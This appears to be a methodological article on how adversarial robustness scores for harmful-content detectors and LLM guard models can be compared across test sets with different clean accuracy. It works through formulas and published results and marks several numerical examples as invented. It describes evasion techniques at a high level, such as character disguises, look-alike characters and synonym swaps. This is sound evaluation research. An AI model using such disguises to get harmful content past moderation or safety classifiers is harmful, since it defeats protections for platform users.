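# Comparing adversarial robustness scores across test sets with different clean accuracy

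## What is measured when a harmful-content detector is attacked

A harmful-content detector is a program that labels a post, message or image as harmful or harmless. Social media platforms use detectors to find hate speech, threats, rumours and extremist material in volumes too large for human moderators, and companies that run chatbots use them to screen what users type and what the chatbot answers. Adversarial robustness is how well a detector keeps giving the right label after someone has altered an item to evade it. Researchers usually measure it by testing the detector on both ordinary and altered items, then summarizing the loss in a single score. Readers compare these scores between papers, often between test sets on which the detectors had different accuracy before the attack. Whether such a comparison is valid depends on what the researchers counted in each test.

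### Detectors, test sets and evasion

Most detectors are machine-learning classifiers trained on examples that people have labelled. The classifier gives each new item a score, typically between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be harmful, and the detector flags the item if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Guard models, the detectors that screen traffic to and from a large language model, work the same way. Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023), in *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, placed a small classifier in front of the language model to block or allow each prompt.

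A test set is a collection of labelled items that the developer keeps out of the training data. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) used two test sets, one of about 64,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and one of 860 tweets. Crowd workers labelled both.

People who post harmful material want to get it past the detector, and changing a single character may be enough. Kurita and colleagues give the example of "shut up" written as "s\*ut up". A human reader hardly notices the change, but a classifier that learned from the usual spelling may no longer recognize the phrase as hostile. The alteration only counts as an attack if the meaning survives. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in its definition of an attack, since a threat rewritten as a remark about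 basketball would evade the detector but would no longer be a threat. Careful studies therefore check their altered items with human readers. Kurita and colleagues had ten participants rate 200 comments, with no participant seeing both versions of the same comment, and found no significant difference in perceived toxicity. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on Chinese text with disguised characters. Two annotators were asked to name the original character behind each disguised form, and they were right 99.1% of the time.

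Only people who post harmful content have a motive to evade a detector, because someone whose post is harmless gains nothing from having it flagged. This is why Kurita and colleagues concentrated on recall, the share of harmful items that the detector flags. *Exploiting Explainability to Design Adversarial Attacks and Evaluate Attack Resilience* (Kumbam, Syed and colleagues, 2023) instead counts an attack on a hate-speech detector as successful if it changes the label in either direction, so a harmless sentence labelled as hate counts as much as a hateful one labelled as harmless.

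### Four outcomes for every item

Clean accuracy, written A, is the share of unaltered test items that the detector labels correctly. Robust accuracy, written R, is the share of all test items that it labels correctly after the attack. The detector's label for each item is right or wrong before the attack and right or wrong after it, which gives four possible outcomes. The letter in each cell of the table stands for the share of test items with that outcome. The four shares add up to 1, and A and R are each the sum of two of them.

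| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the attack** | w | x |
| **Wrong before the attack** | y | z |

Clean accuracy is the sum of the top row, A = w + x, and robust accuracy is the sum of the left-hand column, R = w + y. Their difference, A − R = x − y, is the share of items that the attack changed from correct to incorrect, minus the share that it happened to change from incorrect to correct.

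A paper that reports only accuracy before and after an attack does not show how many items fall into each of the four cells (right both times, wrong both times, right then wrong, wrong then right). For example, if accuracy on a 100-item test set falls from 90% to 75%, the attack may have made 15 right answers wrong and corrected none, or made 20 wrong and corrected 5. In the second case, the attack changed the outcome for 25 items, although accuracy fell by 15 points.

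Disguising a text to fool a detector also corrects many of the detector's wrong decisions. Wang and colleagues compared 176,916 pairs of original and disguised inputs across twelve language models, with four possible labels per item. Only 75.7% of the decisions that were right on the original stayed right on the disguised version, yet accuracy fell by just 5.0 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right. On the smaller, more tightly balanced part of the benchmark, the models' accuracy on original text was about 65%. If the whole benchmark was similar, roughly 16 items in every 100 went from right to wrong and 11 went from wrong to right (this is an estimate from the published figures, not a number that Wang and colleagues report). Ambiguity in the labels probably explains some of these changes. Two human annotators agreed on the labels only modestly before reconciliation (a kappa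 of 0.333, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), and a small disturbance can change a model's decision on a borderline item in either direction.

An attack can even raise a detector's score. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which presents a multilingual moderation model, reports a test on items in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, with random changes to case, punctuation and spelling. The scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful items found with the share of alarms that were justified. OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64.0 to 52.2, while the older LionGuard 1 rose from 58.4 to 64.2. F1 can rise on the same items only if some errors become correct decisions, and the increase does not mean that LionGuard 1 is more than perfectly robust.

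### Three test designs

How many cells of the table a study can fill depends on how it produced the altered items.

An adaptive attack tries changes to an item, using the detector's responses to choose among them, until the label flips or the options run out. Researchers normally attack only items that the detector initially labelled correctly because, as Chai and colleagues explain, the author of a harmful post that the detector already misses has no reason to change it. They compute after-attack accuracy on a merged set of the attacked versions of the initially correct items and the unchanged originals of the initially wrong ones. Under this rule, y is zero by construction, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and the difference between the two consists entirely of items that the attack changed from correct to wrong.

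With a fixed transformation, the researcher applies the same kind of alteration to every item without using the detector. Kurita and colleagues chose this method because, they argued, ordinary users can't see a detector's internal workings or its scores. They listed suspicious words from a separate body of comments and disguised those words wherever they occurred. The altered items can also be stored and reused. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish test set of 900 items, includes a second version of each item with between 1 and 20 random errors, such as typing slips and scanning mistakes. Because every altered item is paired with its original, all four cells can be filled, and y can be large. The results are usually milder than those of an adaptive attack because the procedure doesn't search for the detector's weak spots.

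The third design uses a stored collection of adversarial items that have no unaltered counterparts. Kim and colleagues tested their classifier on several, including the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue corpus and a set of red-team conversations from the AI company Anthropic, both of which crowd workers wrote to provoke chatbots into unsafe answers, and AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. Such a collection gives an adversarial accuracy but no clean accuracy to compare it with. The difference from the score on an ordinary test set is very weak evidence about robustness, because the items differ in topic, length and the share that is harmful, and nobody wrote them with this classifier in mind. In one comparison by Kim and colleagues, a baseline version of their classifier reached an F1 of 64.3 on ordinary Wikipedia comments, 74.9 on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, 81.1 on the Anthropic conversations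 and 92.0 on AdvBench, so subtraction would give a negative loss on all three adversarial collections.

### Four published results that cannot be ranked

The consequences are visible in Chai and colleagues' literature table of recent attacks on harmful-content detectors. Four of its entries concern hate speech alone: Aggarwal and Vishwakarma (2024), Oak (2019), Ocampo and colleagues (2023), and Kumbam and colleagues.

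| Study | Detector | Alteration | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Vishwakarma | ALBERT, a compact language model | Look-alike and invisible characters | Accuracy 91.8% → 13.1% |
| Oak | Random forest, an ensemble of decision trees | Changes to characters | F1 75% → 56% |
| Ocampo and colleagues | HateBERT, a language model adapted to abusive text | Sentences written by a language model | Attack success rate 90.7% |
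| Kumbam and colleagues | LSTM, an older type of neural network | Synonyms and other changes | Accuracy after ÷ accuracy before = 0.7 |

The four results are not directly comparable because they use different measures. ALBERT kept 14% of its accuracy (13.1/91.8) and the LSTM kept 70%, while the random forest kept 75% of its F1 and HateBERT withstood 9% of the attacks. Ranking the attacks by these percentages would make Ocampo and colleagues' the strongest and Oak's the weakest.

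The scores are not directly comparable, first because they measure different quantities. Accuracy counts harmless items that the detector correctly leaves alone, but F1 does not, so an F1 of 75% is not necessarily close to an accuracy of 70%. Chai and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of crafted samples that the detector misclassifies. This excludes items that the detector got wrong before the attack, and they can't be added back for HateBERT because its entry gives no clean accuracy.

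The ratio of 0.7 doesn't show the clean accuracy from which the detector fell. A fall from 90% to 63% would produce it, and so would a fall from 60% to 42% (both pairs are invented). Kumbam and colleagues trained their detectors on two data sets, and the LSTM's clean accuracy was 87% on the first, which has three categories of tweet, and 96% on the second, which has two. They don't say which data set the ratio comes from, so robust accuracy could be about 61% or about 67%. Both estimates assume that the published clean accuracy holds for the attacked sentences, but the attack software could only handle sentences shorter than 100 characters, which excluded a considerable number. The software also sorts its results into successful, failed and skipped, and the definition of the ratio doesn't specify whether a skipped sentence counts as one that the detector withstood.

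Each of the four attacks was tested on a different detector and different items, with nothing held constant. Ranking the attacks would require at least a common detector, common test items, and a shared rule for what counts as success, as well as the clean accuracy on exactly the items attacked, the share of harmful items among them, and the number of changes and attempts each attack was allowed. According to *perturber* (2026), which offers a standard catalogue of 68 text alterations, each study also programs its own version of the alterations it needs, and small differences between the versions keep the results from being directly comparable. A shared catalogue would remove that obstacle, but two studies applying the same alteration could still differ in clean accuracy.

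### Which attack, which defence, which content

People use the same robustness scores to answer at least three different questions, and what has to be held constant depends on the question.

Comparing the strength of attacks requires testing them on the same detector and the same items. Chai and colleagues did this with BERT, a widely used language model, which they trained to recognise rumours in tweets. A character-level attack succeeded on 56.9% of attempts, a synonym attack on 58.3%, a rephrasing attack on 43.6%, and a mixed attack based on the method of Kumbam and colleagues on 75.0%. All four attacks started from the same clean accuracy, so it cannot affect their ranking, though the character-level and synonym attacks scored too closely to rank with confidence. The ranking can change with the detector. Against a defence that combines several models and picks the least uncertain prediction,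 the rephrasing attack succeeded more often than the mixed one, 24.4% to 21.9%.

To compare defences, evaluators keep the items and the attack fixed and change the detector. This changes the starting accuracy, because a defence usually also alters how the detector performs on ordinary items. Chai and colleagues tested reduced versions of their own system, each built on a single language model. The version with RoBERTa had an after-attack accuracy of 78.9% and an attack success rate of 14.8%, compared with 75.8% and 13.6% for XLNet. RoBERTa therefore had the better after-attack accuracy, but XLNet had the better (lower) attack success rate. The two measures can disagree in this way when one detector classifies fewer items correctly before the attack.

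The hardest claim to assess is that one kind of content is more difficult to protect than another. The detector and the attack stay the same, but the test set changes, and the starting accuracy nearly always changes with it. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) claims that simple image transformations defeated OpenAI's image moderation service more easily on self-harm content than on sexual or violent content from the same data set. The cause may lie in the self-harm images themselves, or the service may have recognised them by a narrower margin before they were altered.

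Kurita and colleagues attacked their BERT-based detector on Wikipedia comments and tweets by disguising suspicious words and repeating harmless parts of each text at its end. The detector lost 35% of its recall on the Wikipedia comments and 53% on the tweets. But its recall on unaltered text had been 0.914 on the Wikipedia comments and only 0.721 on the tweets. Again, one cannot tell from these four values alone whether tweets are easier to disguise or the detector was already less reliable on them.

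## Robust accuracy, absolute drop, relative drop and attack success rate

Kurita and colleagues reported that their detector's recall fell by 35% on the Wikipedia comments and 53% on the tweets, relative to its recall on unaltered text. In percentage points, the drops were about 32 and 38. The gap between the two test sets is therefore 18 points when measured by relative drop but about 6 when measured by absolute drop, although both measures are calculated from the same detector decisions.

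### The four formulas

Each of the four common scores follows from the four possible outcomes for an item. As before, w stands for right both times, x for right then wrong, and y for wrong then right.

| Score | From the four outcomes | From clean and robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | w + y | R |
| Absolute drop | x − y | A − R |
| Relative drop | (x − y) / (w + x) | (A − R) / A, or 1 − R/A |
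| Attack success rate (ASR) | x / (w + x) | Unknown unless y = 0 |

Higher robust accuracy is better for the defender, while a higher absolute drop, relative drop or attack success rate is worse. You can calculate both drops from the accuracy before and after the attack, but to calculate the attack success rate you also need to know x separately.

In the earlier example of a fall from 90% to 75%, the relative drop is 15/90, or 16.7%. If the attack corrected no errors, the attack success rate is also 16.7%. If, out of every 100 examples, it made 20 right answers wrong and corrected 5 wrong ones, the attack success rate is 20/90, or 22.2%, while the other three scores stay the same.

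### Why researchers divide by clean accuracy

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the relative drop under the name "performance drop rate". It altered the instructions given to language models, for instance with typing errors, synonyms or irrelevant extra sentences, and measured how much worse the models then did on 13 data sets. It scored classification by accuracy, reading comprehension by F1, and translation by BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches a reference translation. BLEU points and accuracy points are different units, and the models' scores with the original instructions also differed between data sets. The paper concluded that the absolute drop might not allow a meaningful comparison.

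The relative drop is 1 minus the ratio of the total score under the altered instruction to the total score under the original instruction. In a classification task, each item scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the formula becomes 1 − R/A, where R and A are the numbers of right answers under the altered and original instructions.

Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) defend the same choice in *Too Big to Fool* with an example in which one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 60% to 55%. Both models lose 5 points, but Samsami and colleagues argue that the losses differ in importance because the second model started much lower. The relative drops are 6.25% and 8.33%.

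Samsami and colleagues used the relative drop to compare small and large language models from four families on nine multiple-choice benchmarks. They added a hint to each question, naming a wrong option as the correct one. In every family, the larger model had the smaller relative drop. Larger models usually have higher clean accuracy too, and dividing by a higher clean accuracy gives a smaller relative drop, so the division could have produced some of this pattern. But the absolute drop also tended to be larger for the smaller models, so the finding is unlikely to be an artefact of the score.

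The relative drop divides the absolute drop by clean accuracy because a detector can only lose answers it had right. A detector that starts at 60% can lose at most 60 points, so the relative drop is its net loss as a share of the largest possible loss. Equal relative drops would show that two detectors are equally robust only if an attack of a given strength always overturned the same share of right answers, whatever the clean accuracy, and neither paper tests this.

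Researchers still use the relative drop. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) uses it, under the name "performance drop rate", to compare ways of protecting two language models, Llama 3 and Flan-T5, from altered instructions. The most successful method trains a model to rewrite the instruction several times to remove the errors. Agrawal and colleagues report that this reduced the performance drop rate by 59.2%, which is a relative change in a relative drop. Averaged over the two kinds of alteration, the rate fell from about 0.126 to 0.051. For a model with a clean accuracy of 80% (an invented figure), accuracy under the altered instructions would rise from about 70% to about 76%.

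In other recent work, Chai and colleagues report after-attack accuracy and attack success rate, and *SinoGlyphBench* reports its main performance loss as an absolute drop.

### When relative drop and attack success rate are equal

Under the usual rule for adaptive attacks, y = 0, because the researcher attacks only the initially correct items. The attack success rate is x/A, which means that x = A × ASR. Robust accuracy is what remains of A after subtracting x:

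R = A − A × ASR = A(1 − ASR)

Solving for ASR gives (A − R)/A, so ASR equals the relative drop under this rule. Any two of A, R and ASR determine the third.

Published figures fit the formula. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compares defences for text classifiers and lists attack success rate and performance drop rate as separate metrics. One undefended classifier's accuracy on a set of film-review sentences fell from 93.36% to 6.59% when attacked with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms. The relative drop is 86.77/93.36, or 92.94%, which matches the reported attack success rate. A second attack program, TextBugger, had a success rate of 59.29%. The reported average performance drop rate, 76.11%, is the mean of the two attack success rates. If a defence improves both metrics, the second improvement is therefore not independent evidence that it works.

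The equality depends on the denominator of the attack success rate. Wang and Lin define the score as the percentage of attacks that make the model misclassify. They don't specify whether items the model already got wrong count as attacks, but their numbers show that they don't. In other papers, the choice of denominator can change the score a great deal. Suppose that a detector's accuracy falls from 60% to 42% and the attack corrects no errors (invented figures). The attack overturns 30% of the initially correct items, which is 18% of all items, and the detector is now wrong on 58% of them. A paper could call any of these three percentages the attack success rate.

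### Fixed transformations and corrected errors

With a fixed transformation, y need not be zero, and two rates describe what happens. Let f be the share of initially right decisions that become wrong, and g the share of initially wrong decisions that become right. Then x = fA and y = g(1 − A), and robust accuracy is the right decisions that survive plus the wrong ones that the alteration corrects:

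R = A(1 − f) + g(1 − A)

Subtracting this from A gives the absolute drop, fA − g(1 − A). Dividing by A gives

relative drop = f − g(1 − A)/A

The attack success rate is f, so the relative drop is now smaller than it by g(1 − A)/A. The ratio (1 − A)/A is the number of initially wrong items per initially right item. It is small when the detector is accurate and grows quickly as accuracy falls.

In the following invented example, the alteration spoils 30% of right decisions and corrects 10% of wrong ones on both test sets.

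| | Easy test set | Hard test set |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy | 67% | 46% |
| Absolute drop | 28 points | 14 points |
| Relative drop | 29.5% | 23.3% |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 30% |

The share of right decisions that the alteration turns wrong is the same on both sets, as is the share of wrong decisions that it turns right. Yet the relative drop is six points lower on the hard set, because that set has more wrong decisions to correct. The absolute drop is half as large there. Someone comparing either score could conclude that the hard content was better protected.

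The difference can be much larger in real data. In *SinoGlyphBench*, accuracy fell by 5.0 points, a relative drop of about 8% if clean accuracy was about 65% throughout. Yet 24.3% of correct decisions became wrong, about three times the relative drop.

Corrections can also outnumber losses, which makes the relative drop negative. With f = 0.30 and g = 0.10, this happens when clean accuracy is below 25%. Zhu and colleagues found many negative values when they gave one model instructions they had altered to mislead another. Their attacks do consult a model, but they alter a single instruction for the whole test set, so the change can correct some answers while it spoils others. In the most extreme case, instructions altered against Flan-T5 and given to Vicuna produced an average performance drop rate of −1.39, which means that Vicuna's score under the altered instructions was, on average, 2.39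 times its score under the originals.

Robust accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the relative drop can't be lower than 1 − 1/A, where A is clean accuracy. A relative drop of −1.39 therefore requires a clean accuracy below 42%, and at least one of the cases behind Vicuna's average must have had a clean score that low. A few cases with very low clean accuracy can distort an average, because the relative drop can never exceed 1 but could in principle reach −19 for a model that starts at 5%.

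### Counting right answers or counting errors

The relative drop is the number of right answers lost divided by the original number of right answers. One could equally well divide the increase in errors by the original number of errors. In Samsami and colleagues' example, the model that falls from 80% to 75% goes from 20 errors per 100 items to 25, an increase of 25%. The model that falls from 60% to 55% goes from 40 errors to 45, an increase of 12.5%. The 60% model does worse by the first calculation and the 80% model by the second.

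A higher starting accuracy makes the conflict sharper, as in this invented pair:

| | Easy test set | Hard test set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% → 85% | 60% → 50% |
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 10 points |
| Relative drop | 10.5% | 16.7% |
| Errors per 100 items | 5 → 15 | 40 → 50 |
| Errors after ÷ errors before | 3 | 1.25 |

The detector lost a smaller share of its correct answers on the easy set than on the hard set, but its errors tripled on the easy set and grew by a quarter on the hard set.

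If two test sets with different clean accuracy have the same absolute drop D, the relative loss of right answers and the relative growth in errors always disagree about which set was affected more. This is because the relative loss of right answers, D/A, shrinks as clean accuracy A rises, while the relative growth in errors, D/(1 − A), grows. The two measures can also disagree when the drops differ. If accuracy falls from 60% to 50% on the hard set and starts at 95% on the easy set, they disagree for any easy-set drop between 1.25 and 15.8 percentage points, and agree outside that range.

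Accuracy and error rate contain the same information, so neither is a mathematically better baseline, but the practical question sometimes favors one. If every item in the test set is harmful, the errors are the posts that get past the detector, and a moderator handling them will care that there are three times as many. Someone who wants to know how often an evader succeeds with a post the detector would otherwise have caught needs the relative drop. Log-odds treat right answers and errors symmetrically, but using them requires other assumptions.

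### Ranking attacks on one detector

The choice of score doesn't change how attacks rank when they target the same detector on the same test set. Clean accuracy A is then constant, so an attack that leaves a lower robust accuracy R has a larger absolute drop A − R, a larger relative drop 1 − R/A and a larger error ratio (1 − R)/(1 − A). If the attacks can't correct the detector's errors, the attack success rate equals the relative drop, so it gives the same order. Chai and colleagues' ranking of four attacks on BERT would therefore be the same with any of these scores.

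Attack success rate can rank attacks differently from the other three measures when an attack corrects some of the detector's errors. In an invented example, a detector labels 90 of 100 items correctly. An adaptive attack makes 15 of them wrong and corrects none, which leaves 75 right. A fixed transformation makes 20 wrong and corrects 8, which leaves 78 right. The adaptive attack lowers accuracy more, but the fixed transformation has the higher attack success rate, 22.2% against 16.7%. Comparing an adaptive attack with a fixed transformation therefore requires the outcomes of individual items as well as the two accuracies.

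### Ranking defences

A new defence usually changes clean accuracy, and the scores can then rank detectors differently. Suppose that attacks lower one detector's accuracy from 95% to 57% and another's from 75% to 52.5%, without correcting any existing errors (invented figures). The second detector looks more robust by attack success rate, at 30% against 40%, but the first has higher robust accuracy because it still labels more items correctly after the attack.

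Robust accuracy is R = A(1 − ASR), where A is clean accuracy and ASR is attack success rate. The detector with the higher attack success rate therefore has the higher robust accuracy if the ratio of its clean accuracy to the other detector's is greater than the ratio of the other detector's survival rate (1 − ASR) to its own. Here the ratio of clean accuracies is 95/75, or 1.27, and the ratio of survival rates is 70/60, or 1.17.

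Chai and colleagues tested their single-model detectors on rumour tweets with "known" attacks, of kinds used in training, and with a "new" attack of a kind not used in training. The last column of the table estimates clean accuracy by dividing after-attack accuracy by 1 − ASR, because Chai and colleagues list no clean accuracy beside these results.

| Detector | Attacks | After-attack accuracy | ASR | Implied clean accuracy |
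|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | Known | 75.81% | 13.56% | 87.7% |
| ALBERT | Known | 77.32% | 17.88% | 94.2% |
| XLNet | New | 68.77% | 23.05% | 89.4% |
| ALBERT | New | 66.42% | 30.51% | 95.6% |

Against the known attacks, ALBERT's after-attack accuracy is 1.5 points higher than XLNet's, but XLNet's attack success rate is 4.3 points lower than ALBERT's. The standard deviations of these four figures are all between 0.5 and 0.8 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gaps. However, the test set has only 643 tweets, so the accuracy gap amounts to about ten tweets.

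The implied clean accuracies explain the disagreement, but they are only approximate. By Chai and colleagues' definitions, y is zero and the formula should hold exactly, so the known and new attacks should give the same clean accuracy for a detector on a given test set. The estimates instead differ by 1.7 points for XLNet and 1.4 for ALBERT, so the actual computation must depart from the formula somewhere. Both pairs of estimates still put ALBERT more than six points ahead on unaltered tweets. Against the known attacks, that lead gave ALBERT higher robust accuracy despite its higher attack success rate. Against the new attack, the gap in attack success rate widened to 7.5 points, and XLNet was better on both measures.

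When robust accuracy and attack success rate favour different detectors, the one with higher robust accuracy is the better choice if the aim is to make the most correct decisions. Under the formula, it can have a worse attack success rate only if its clean accuracy is also higher, so it is ahead both before and after the attack. Only some people try to evade a detector. If a share q of items comes from them, overall accuracy is (1 − q)A + qR, and a detector that is ahead on both A and R is ahead for every value of q. On these figures, ALBERT would make more correct decisions than XLNet on any mixture of ordinary tweets and tweets altered by the known attacks. XLNet's lower attack success rate means that its correct decisions were harder to overturn, but it made fewer correct decisions before the attack.

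Attack success rate alone can even favour a defence that lowers accuracy throughout. Wang and Lin tested two adversarial training methods, PGD and TAVAT, which train a model on small worst-case changes to its internal representation of the words. They used TextFooler to attack the models on common-sense question answering.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
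| None | 59.87% | 48.24% | 19.43% |
| PGD | 59.11% | 48.01% | 18.77% |
| TAVAT | 60.81% | 48.51% | 20.22% |

With PGD, the model was slightly less accurate than the undefended model both before and after the attack, yet its attack success rate improved. With TAVAT, both accuracies were slightly higher than the undefended model's, but the attack success rate got worse. The differences in accuracy under attack are about three questions out of 1,221, too few to show that either method helps or harms, but the results still show that attack success rate can improve while both accuracies fall.

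In the extreme case, a detector labels every item harmless. No alteration can change its decisions, so its absolute drop, relative drop and attack success rate are all zero. Only its accuracy shows that it catches nothing. Wang and Lin left generative language models out of their benchmark for a related reason. They had found in preliminary tests that these models performed poorly on unaltered text, and they considered it misleading to report a high accuracy under attack or a low attack success rate without taking that into account.

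## Why the same attack scores differently on easy and hard test sets

Test sets for different kinds of content usually differ in clean accuracy. A detector may score only 60% on a test set because most of its decisions are close calls, it is guessing on many items, or many of the labels are wrong. Compared with its effect on an easier set, the same attack usually causes a larger relative drop in accuracy when the low score comes from close calls, and a smaller one when it comes from guessing or wrong labels.

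### Small margins

An item's margin is the distance of its score from the decision threshold, positive if the detector's label is right and negative if it is wrong. In an invented example, a detector flags posts that score above 0.5 as threats. A threat that scores 0.90 has a margin of 0.40, and one that scores 0.55 has a margin of 0.05. An alteration that lowers both scores by 0.10 hides only the second. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) give the rule in *CivicBench*, a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated political video. A correct label stays correct if the item's margin is larger than the attack's reach, the farthest the attack can move the score towards the wrong side. This holds for any detector that compares a score with a threshold.

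A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the margins on a test set follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean m and standard deviation 1, and that the attack subtracts 1 from every margin. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Accuracy is the share of margins above zero, so

A = Φ(m) and R = Φ(m − 1)

A clean accuracy of 95% requires a mean of m = 1.645. The attack lowers the mean to 0.645, which gives a robust accuracy of Φ(0.645), or about 74.1%. The detector therefore loses 20.9 points, or 22% of its correct answers. At a clean accuracy of 60%, m is 0.253. The attack lowers the mean to −0.747, so robust accuracy falls to 22.8% and the detector loses 62% of its correct answers.

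| Clean accuracy | m | Robust accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.645 | 74.1% | 20.9 points | 22% |
| 80% | 0.842 | 43.7% | 36.3 points | 45% |
| 69.1% | 0.500 | 30.9% | 38.3 points | 55% |
| 60% | 0.253 | 22.8% | 37.2 points | 62% |

The absolute drop is the share of items with margins between 0 and 1, since those are the right answers that the attack can overturn. It is largest when the curve is centred on that interval, at m = 0.5, where clean accuracy is 69.1%. The 80% and 60% sets lie on either side of this peak and have almost the same absolute drop, although their relative drops differ by 17 points. If the attack subtracts s instead of 1, the peak is at m = s/2, so an attack twice as strong has its largest absolute drop at a clean accuracy of 84%. The relative drop keeps rising as clean accuracy falls, because a growing share of the remaining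 right answers are close to the threshold.

In Kurita and colleagues' results, recall on Wikipedia comments started at 0.914 and fell by 35%, which in the model requires an attack that subtracts 1.13. The same attack would reduce recall on the tweets, which started at 0.721, by 59%, compared with the reported 53%. The tweets therefore lost slightly less than the model predicts from their lower starting recall, so their larger relative drop is poor evidence that tweets are easier to disguise.

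The prediction assumes that margins have the same spread on both test sets and that the attack moves every item equally far. Changing the first assumption can reverse the result. Suppose the hard set has the same mean margin as the 95% set, 1.645, but a standard deviation of 6.49 (invented figures). Clean accuracy is again 60%, but now because the detector is often wrong by a wide margin. Few items lie near the threshold, so subtracting 1 lowers accuracy only to 54%, a relative drop of 10%, which is less than half the relative drop on the easy set.

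On the second assumption, Cakiroglu and colleagues measured how far attacks could push the scores of individual video clips. When each pixel could change by four gray levels instead of one, the push grew by a factor of 3.8 to 4.4 for detectors built on one attack-resistant encoder (the part that turns video frames into numbers). From each clip's margin and its push at one gray level, they predicted the share of clips that would change label at four, to within 11 percentage points. This supports treating an attack as a push of measurable size, but they measured the push separately for each clip, so it doesn't show that every clip moves equally far. The size of the push also depended mainly on the encoder. The median AI-generated clip withstood pixel changes of 0.08 gray levels with a detector called STREAM, and between 5.3 and 8.4 with detectors on the resistant encoder. A constant push is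 therefore more plausible for one detector on two test sets than for two different detectors.

### A guessing floor

Some attacks remove all the information a detector uses, so it can only guess at random. On a balanced two-class test set, its accuracy then falls to 50%. Suppose, with invented figures, that accuracy before the attack was 95% on an easy set and 60% on a hard one. The relative drop is 45/95, or 47%, on the easy set, but only 10/60, or 17%, on the hard set. The hard set therefore appears far more robust, even though the detector is guessing on both.

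If a transformation ruins every item and the two labels are equally common, the relative drop is 1 − 1/(2A), where A is clean accuracy. If it ruins only a share d of the items, chosen without regard to the detector's original decision, the relative drop is d times that amount. With 40% of items ruined, the drop would be 19% on the easy set and 7% on the hard one, the opposite of the order that small margins produced. The drop is smaller on the hard set because a coin flip on the ruined items also corrects half of the detector's earlier errors there, and the hard set has more of them.

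An adaptive attack has no such floor and can push accuracy far below what a coin would achieve, as in ALBERT's fall to 13.1%.

Language models that lose the information they need tend to give the same answer to most questions. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another. With all nouns deleted, one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, gave the same answer to 96–99% of the items on three data sets. Always giving one answer scores the same as guessing at random if the labels are equally common, but it can score much higher or lower if they are not.

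Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results also show how a floor at chance accuracy can hide a difference in robustness. They compared MNLI, a standard benchmark with three possible labels, with ANLI, for which annotators wrote sentences intended to fool strong models. Mistral Large 3 answered 80.7% of the intact MNLI items correctly and 63.6% of the ANLI items. To correct for guessing, they measured how much of the model's accuracy above chance remained without the nouns, and found 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI. These figures correspond to accuracies of about 50% on MNLI and 40% on ANLI, which are relative drops of about 38% and 37%. The model was therefore about equally robust on both benchmarks when measured by relative drop, although its accuracy on ANLI was only about 7 points above the one-in-three chance level.

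### Wrong labels

A detector can also score badly because the answer key is wrong. Suppose that a detector is truly right on 95% of items and a fixed transformation overturns 30% of those right answers without correcting any errors. True accuracy falls from 95% to 66.5%. Now suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong, at random. A right decision counts as right only if the label is also right, while a wrong decision counts as right if the label is wrong in the same way, as it must be with two classes. Measured accuracy is therefore

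A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

The same formula applies after the attack, with R in place of A. With 10% wrong labels, clean accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, and robust accuracy is 0.665 × 0.9 + 0.335 × 0.1, or 63.2%.

| Wrong labels | Measured clean accuracy | Measured robust accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 66.5% | 30% |
| 10% | 86% | 63.2% | 26.5% |
| 20% | 77% | 59.9% | 22.2% |

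All of these figures are invented. The detector and the attack are the same in every row, but as the labels get worse, the test set looks harder and the detector looks more robust. When the attack flips a correct decision on a mislabelled item, the new decision is wrong but matches the label, so the researcher counts it as a correction. These false corrections cancel some of the real losses.

Attacking only the initially correct items, as adaptive attacks usually do, largely removes the problem because it skips most of the mislabelled items and doesn't count the false corrections. With the figures above, robust accuracy would still be too low, but the relative drop would stay between 29.6% and 30.9% even with 20% wrong labels. The exact value depends on how the attack affects the few items on which the detector and the label are both wrong. Two studies of the same noisy test set could therefore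 report different relative drops for equally damaging attacks only because one altered every item and the other altered just the initially correct ones.

Label error rates of 10% and 20% occur in practice. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) lists rates of 9.0% and 40.2% for two sets of human labels on the same collection of small images, and 18.5% for a collection of food photographs. For harmful text, *Protect* (2025) cites earlier controlled studies in which ignoring the surrounding conversation led to wrong labels on about 5% of posts.

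Labels from a language model can be much worse. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the model Haiku labelled about 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, a data set of news comments. It flagged 65.1% of the comments that were toxic according to the human reference labels and 18.8% of those that were not. Since it flagged 22.3% overall, about 7.6% of the comments must have been toxic by the reference labels, and Haiku must have disagreed with those labels on about 20% of all comments, mostly by flagging harmless ones. Nearly four in five of the comments it flagged were harmless according to the human labels, so a set of toxic comments built from Haiku's labels would contain mostly harmless ones.

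*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes random label flips as a simplifying assumption and notes that disagreement about toxicity often reflects differences in meaning rather than mistakes. People disagree most about borderline posts, and the detector probably has small margins on these posts too. In that case, a noisy test set would combine label noise with small margins, which affect the relative drop in opposite directions.

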